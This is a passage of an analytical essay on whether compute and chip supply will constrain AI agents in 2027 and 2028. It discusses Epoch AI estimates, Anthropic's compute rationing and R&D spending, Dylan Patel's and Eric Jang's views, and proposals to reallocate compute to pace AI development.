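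Epoch AI concluded in August that money was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading developers' growth. But The Information's summary of a panel it held with executives from three cloud companies names capital as the main bottleneck. The summary cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion. At that price, the $34.5 billion and the $15.2 billion together pay for roughly one gigawatt, and the industry is planning for many gigawatts.

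Figures from the autumn of 2026 partly support both. Chips were still selling, with Broadcom shipping TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter, double the quarter before. But the big cloud companies were nearing the limit of what they could fund themselves. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* had projected that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in that same quarter. Beyond that point they have to borrow, sell shares or draw down savings to keep expanding, and the buildout depends more on outsiders' confidence. Douglas's emphasis on belief therefore applies better to lenders in 2027 than to Amodei in February.

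### Rationing and physical limits

A company can run out of compute at the prices it charges long before the world runs out of chips. AI subscription prices had mostly stayed the same, so when users wanted more than Anthropic could provide, it limited usage instead of raising prices until demand fell enough. Rental prices for AI chips did rise, by about 30% during the first months of 2026 according to Epoch AI, which attributes the increase mainly to Anthropic and OpenAI. An increase of that size reflects a real shortage, but not obviously a severe one.

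The most valuable AI workers would still be worth using after much larger price increases. A 30% rise would bring the cost of inference for one of the AI researchers in Anthropic's August experiment from about $4 an hour to $5.20, still far below a human's pay. Even at ten times the price, an employer with suitable work would have reason to prefer the AI. Higher prices would displace less valuable uses first, and there were many of them. The five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and much of the rest ran systems such as those that choose advertisements and videos.

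The supply of chips would limit the number of AI workers even if every chip were used to run them. If the other 60% of the world's computing power served Kimi as well as the Nvidia racks do (a generous assumption for older chips), and capacity grew 3.4 times a year until the end of 2027, the world could generate about 14 billion tokens a second with long contexts. That would run 50 million AI workers at the Apple rate of 290 tokens a second each, which matches Douglas's "tens of millions". They could cover the work of every software engineer alive, but nowhere near all office work. With medium contexts, the same capacity would run 600 million AI workers, and compute would hardly be a bottleneck.

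The rate of chip production could limit the leading developers before the total amount of compute does. They have been growing faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute, and their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples. They hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Once there is little left to take, quadrupling every year would require the world to more than double its annual spending on chips and data centres each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

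## Responses and later commentary

The podcast episode set off a long discussion on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. In the copy on the site frontpage, most commenters argued about whether language models think, perhaps because the link was titled "How Does Claude 4 Think?". The commenters did not discuss the episode's four minutes on inference.

Two comments bear indirectly on the inference forecast. One listener highlighted the guests' claim that office work could be automated without better algorithms. If so, demand for AI workers could grow without a research breakthrough. Another complained that Douglas and Bricken were "talking their book", meaning that they were promoting their employer. The forecast only partly serves that purpose, because Anthropic gains if people believe its agents will be in great demand but has little reason to tell customers that it may be unable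 to serve them.

### Eric Jang's essay and Douglas's endorsement

Douglas gave the clearest later sign of his view when he wrote that he agreed "100%" with the conclusions of a February 2026 essay by the roboticist Eric Jang. Jang warned that even people who expect AGI soon underestimate how short of compute they will be.

Jang was generalising from the two months he had spent using Claude Code to rebuild AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. He wrote a standard command for experiments, which has the model write the code, run it, save the data and report its findings and what is still unknown. He can also ask for ten experiments in a row, each designed based on the one before. He leaves an agent doing research overnight, then reads its reports in the morning and asks for five more investigations in parallel.

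He expects other scientists to work this way soon, companies to run agents constantly to revise schedules and clean up old code, and armies to use them to simulate wars. These agents would run whether or not anyone was waiting for an answer, so demand for compute would no longer depend on how many questions people have time to type.

Jang does not estimate how many tokens or chips this would take. His only numerical comparison is with air conditioning, which he says uses 10% of the world's electricity, while data centres use less than 1%. The comparison shows how much electricity a useful technology can come to use, but not whether or when AI will use as much.

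In Anthropic's August experiment, each AI researcher wrote at most 44 tokens a second, so a person running five of them around the clock would use up to 220, not far below the Apple rate of 290. At 220 tokens a second each, the 14 billion tokens a second that the world might generate with long contexts at the end of 2027 would be enough for roughly 64 million people working like Jang, about twice the number of software engineers.

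Douglas's "100%" endorsement is weaker evidence than it appears. The essay also explains how models learned to reason, advises software companies to reorganise and calls the AI 2027 scenario plausible, and he may have been endorsing any of these points. He did not repeat his dates of 2027 and 2028.

In August 2026 Douglas and an Anthropic colleague, Nicholas Marwell, recorded an interview with the investor Joe Lonsdale. In an abridged Chinese translation, Huxiu's *Anthropic核心技术负责人称蒸馏会毁掉前沿研发，中美AI竞赛不会单边暂停* (2026), Douglas says that 18 months earlier he was still writing his code line by line, but that by August he could give a model one or two days' work, as he would a junior colleague. He says several models were working for him during the interview. This is close to the drop-in worker he had predicted, at least for his own job.

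In biology, one of the two guests worries more about whether there will be enough laboratories than about whether AI can supply enough useful intelligence. AI workers in such fields might spend much of their time waiting for experiments, so firms would need fewer of these workers.

### Dylan Patel on who will get the chips

Dylan Patel, the founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects the companies that build AI workers to compete with those workers for chips. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were getting about a third of the compute coming online that year. He expects them to control most of the world's usable compute within a few years because they earn more from it than other buyers do. A megawatt of compute rents for $10 million to $15 million, and Anthropic's revenue has reached as much as $50 million per megawatt. Ignoring other costs,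 the rent could more than triple before Anthropic lost money on it. A company earning $20 million per megawatt would drop out of the bidding at a much lower price.

Anthropic has already committed to buying compute on this scale. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, takes the $567 billion figure from the company's S-1, the filing required before a company sells shares in the United States. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion and thinks the company will need more.

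If the leading developers used all these chips to serve customers, the best AI workers would become more plentiful. But Patel also sees them moving compute from inference to research. Each megawatt they move could have earned tens of millions of dollars, so they must expect the research to be worth more.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, explains why they might. Researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, so when AI helps them produce more ideas, extra compute becomes more useful. He uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

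software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI doubles research labour and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of only about 1.5. Doubling the compute as well would double the speed. On this model, good AI researchers increase their employer's demand for chips.

Suppose a developer grows from 100 chips to 300 in a year, while the share that serves customers falls from 40% to 20%. The number of chips serving customers then rises only from 40 to 60. If customers want three times as much as before, half of their demand goes unmet. They could turn to firms that run freely available models, but those firms would be renting chips at prices the leading developers had pushed up.

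Anthropic's spending fits this pattern. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that the company spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference for customers in 2025, which puts the customer share at about 40%. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company's compute cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, with less than a third of that spent on serving customers. Total spending was running at 2.6 times its average 2025 rate, and spending on serving customers at no more than 2.2 times. The two years' figures may use different definitions, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

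Anthropic's rationing in early 2026 reflected its priorities as well as the number of chips it had. Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment* quotes chief financial officer Krishna Rao as saying that the company keeps a minimum amount of compute for developing models, "even if it means it's harder to serve customers".

In September 2026, Anthropic published some figures on its use of compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Days earlier, Amodei had called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company considers compute one of the easiest parts of AI research for outsiders to verify, which would make it useful for enforcing an agreement to slow down.

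According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, AI-driven research took about 12% of Anthropic's research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, and safety work took about 6%. Both are shares of research compute, so they cannot confirm that chips were moving away from customers. But the 12% shows that "research" and "AI workers" overlap, because some of the chips that customers did without were running AI researchers for Anthropic.

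A developer can go only so far in this direction, because customers pay for the research. Compute costs equalled 58% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). A company that let its service deteriorate too far would soon struggle to pay for its chips.

Governments or developers could also reverse the shift. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies disclose how they use their compute, have an auditor check the figures and then move chips away from research on more capable models. (Dean also made the forecast behind the figure of 100 million chips.) In their illustration, which does not use any real company's data, customers' share of compute rises from 19% to 51%, giving them 2.7 times as much inference without any new chips. Larsen and Dean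 want to delay an explosion in AI capabilities, but their proposal would also relieve a shortage of AI workers.

### Why inference might not be the main limit

The falling cost of running models is one of several trends that could prevent a lasting shortage. Second Thoughts reports that the major American developers have been cutting the cost of any given level of ability tenfold each year. An employer whose model can already do a bookkeeper's job doesn't need a more capable one, so the same budget soon pays for many more AI bookkeepers.

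The trade magazine R&D World cites a slower forecast by the consultancy Gartner, which expects the cost of running a trillion-parameter model to fall by more than 90% between 2025 and 2030. It adds that agents need 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as chatbots. With costs down 90%, a task that moved from a chatbot to an agent would cost from half as much to three times as much as before. But the move would increase token use only once, and costs could keep falling afterwards.

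The policy writer Anton Leicht, whom Second Thoughts quotes, replies that only last year's abilities get cheaper. The newest models have become more expensive to use. Marwell similarly told Lonsdale that simple code completion is now worth almost nothing, while each further gain in intelligence could be worth far more than the one before. Rao says customers switch to a new Opus model as soon as it appears. Marwell and Rao both work for a company that sells expensive models, but Rao concedes that a new generation can be three times cheaper to serve as well as far more capable.

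Customers' spending gives some support to each side. Vercel runs a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. In July 2026, Anthropic received 65% of the money spent there and supplied 30% of the tokens, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue*. Customers paid over four times as much per token for Anthropic's models as for other companies' models, so they evidently thought the difference in quality mattered. Yet they got 70% of their tokens from other companies. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, discusses an August Financial Times story that reported weak demand for Anthropic's top model. The most likely result is a divided market, with the best AI workers in short supply and cheaper ones fairly easy to get.

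Chip production could also catch up. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold in the past year. One chapter of Dylan Patel's August interview is about how $6 billion spent on chip factories enables more than $1 trillion of revenue for the businesses at the end of the supply chain. Returns like that should attract investment, as Douglas expected. But until new factories open, AI has to take capacity from other products, and there may soon be little left to take. Second Thoughts cites a forecast that AI will use most of the world's production of DRAM, the standard kind of computer memory, in 2026 and 69% of it in 2027.

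Slow adoption is a more serious objection to Douglas's dates. Astral Codex Ten's *Define AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work* gives such an AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027. According to commenters there, the author's central forecast allows up to ten more years before AI does half of all knowledge jobs, and the chance of this happening by 2030 is only 1 in 16. Companies would then need far fewer AI workers in 2027 and 2028 than Dwarkesh Patel's question assumed. But compute can run short before AI does half of all knowledge jobs, as it did at Anthropic early in 2026, when much of the company's growth came from coding.

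The models may also not be good enough yet. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a test of six models on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. If firms cannot trust AI with whole jobs, the models' ability limits their use of AI before compute does. But an agent that falls short of this standard still uses tokens, and it uses more if someone has it try again.

Some of the demand may also have been wasteful. R&D World describes a fashion for "tokenmaxxing", in which companies measured how much their staff spent on AI, and cites critics who said it was largely over by mid-2026. The practice may have contributed to high token use at firms such as Meta and Apple. Anthropic's annualised sales still grew from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, according to figures Willison collected.

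Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter, to 45% by Mowshowitz's figure. He mainly blames customers' dislike of its recent models and stronger competition from OpenAI, not a lack of chips. Customers who left for OpenAI still needed inference, so total demand may have slowed less. Even 45% a quarter would multiply revenue by 4.4 in a year, about as fast as the capacity to run agents has been growing. Since token prices tend to fall, the number of tokens customers want could be growing faster than revenue.
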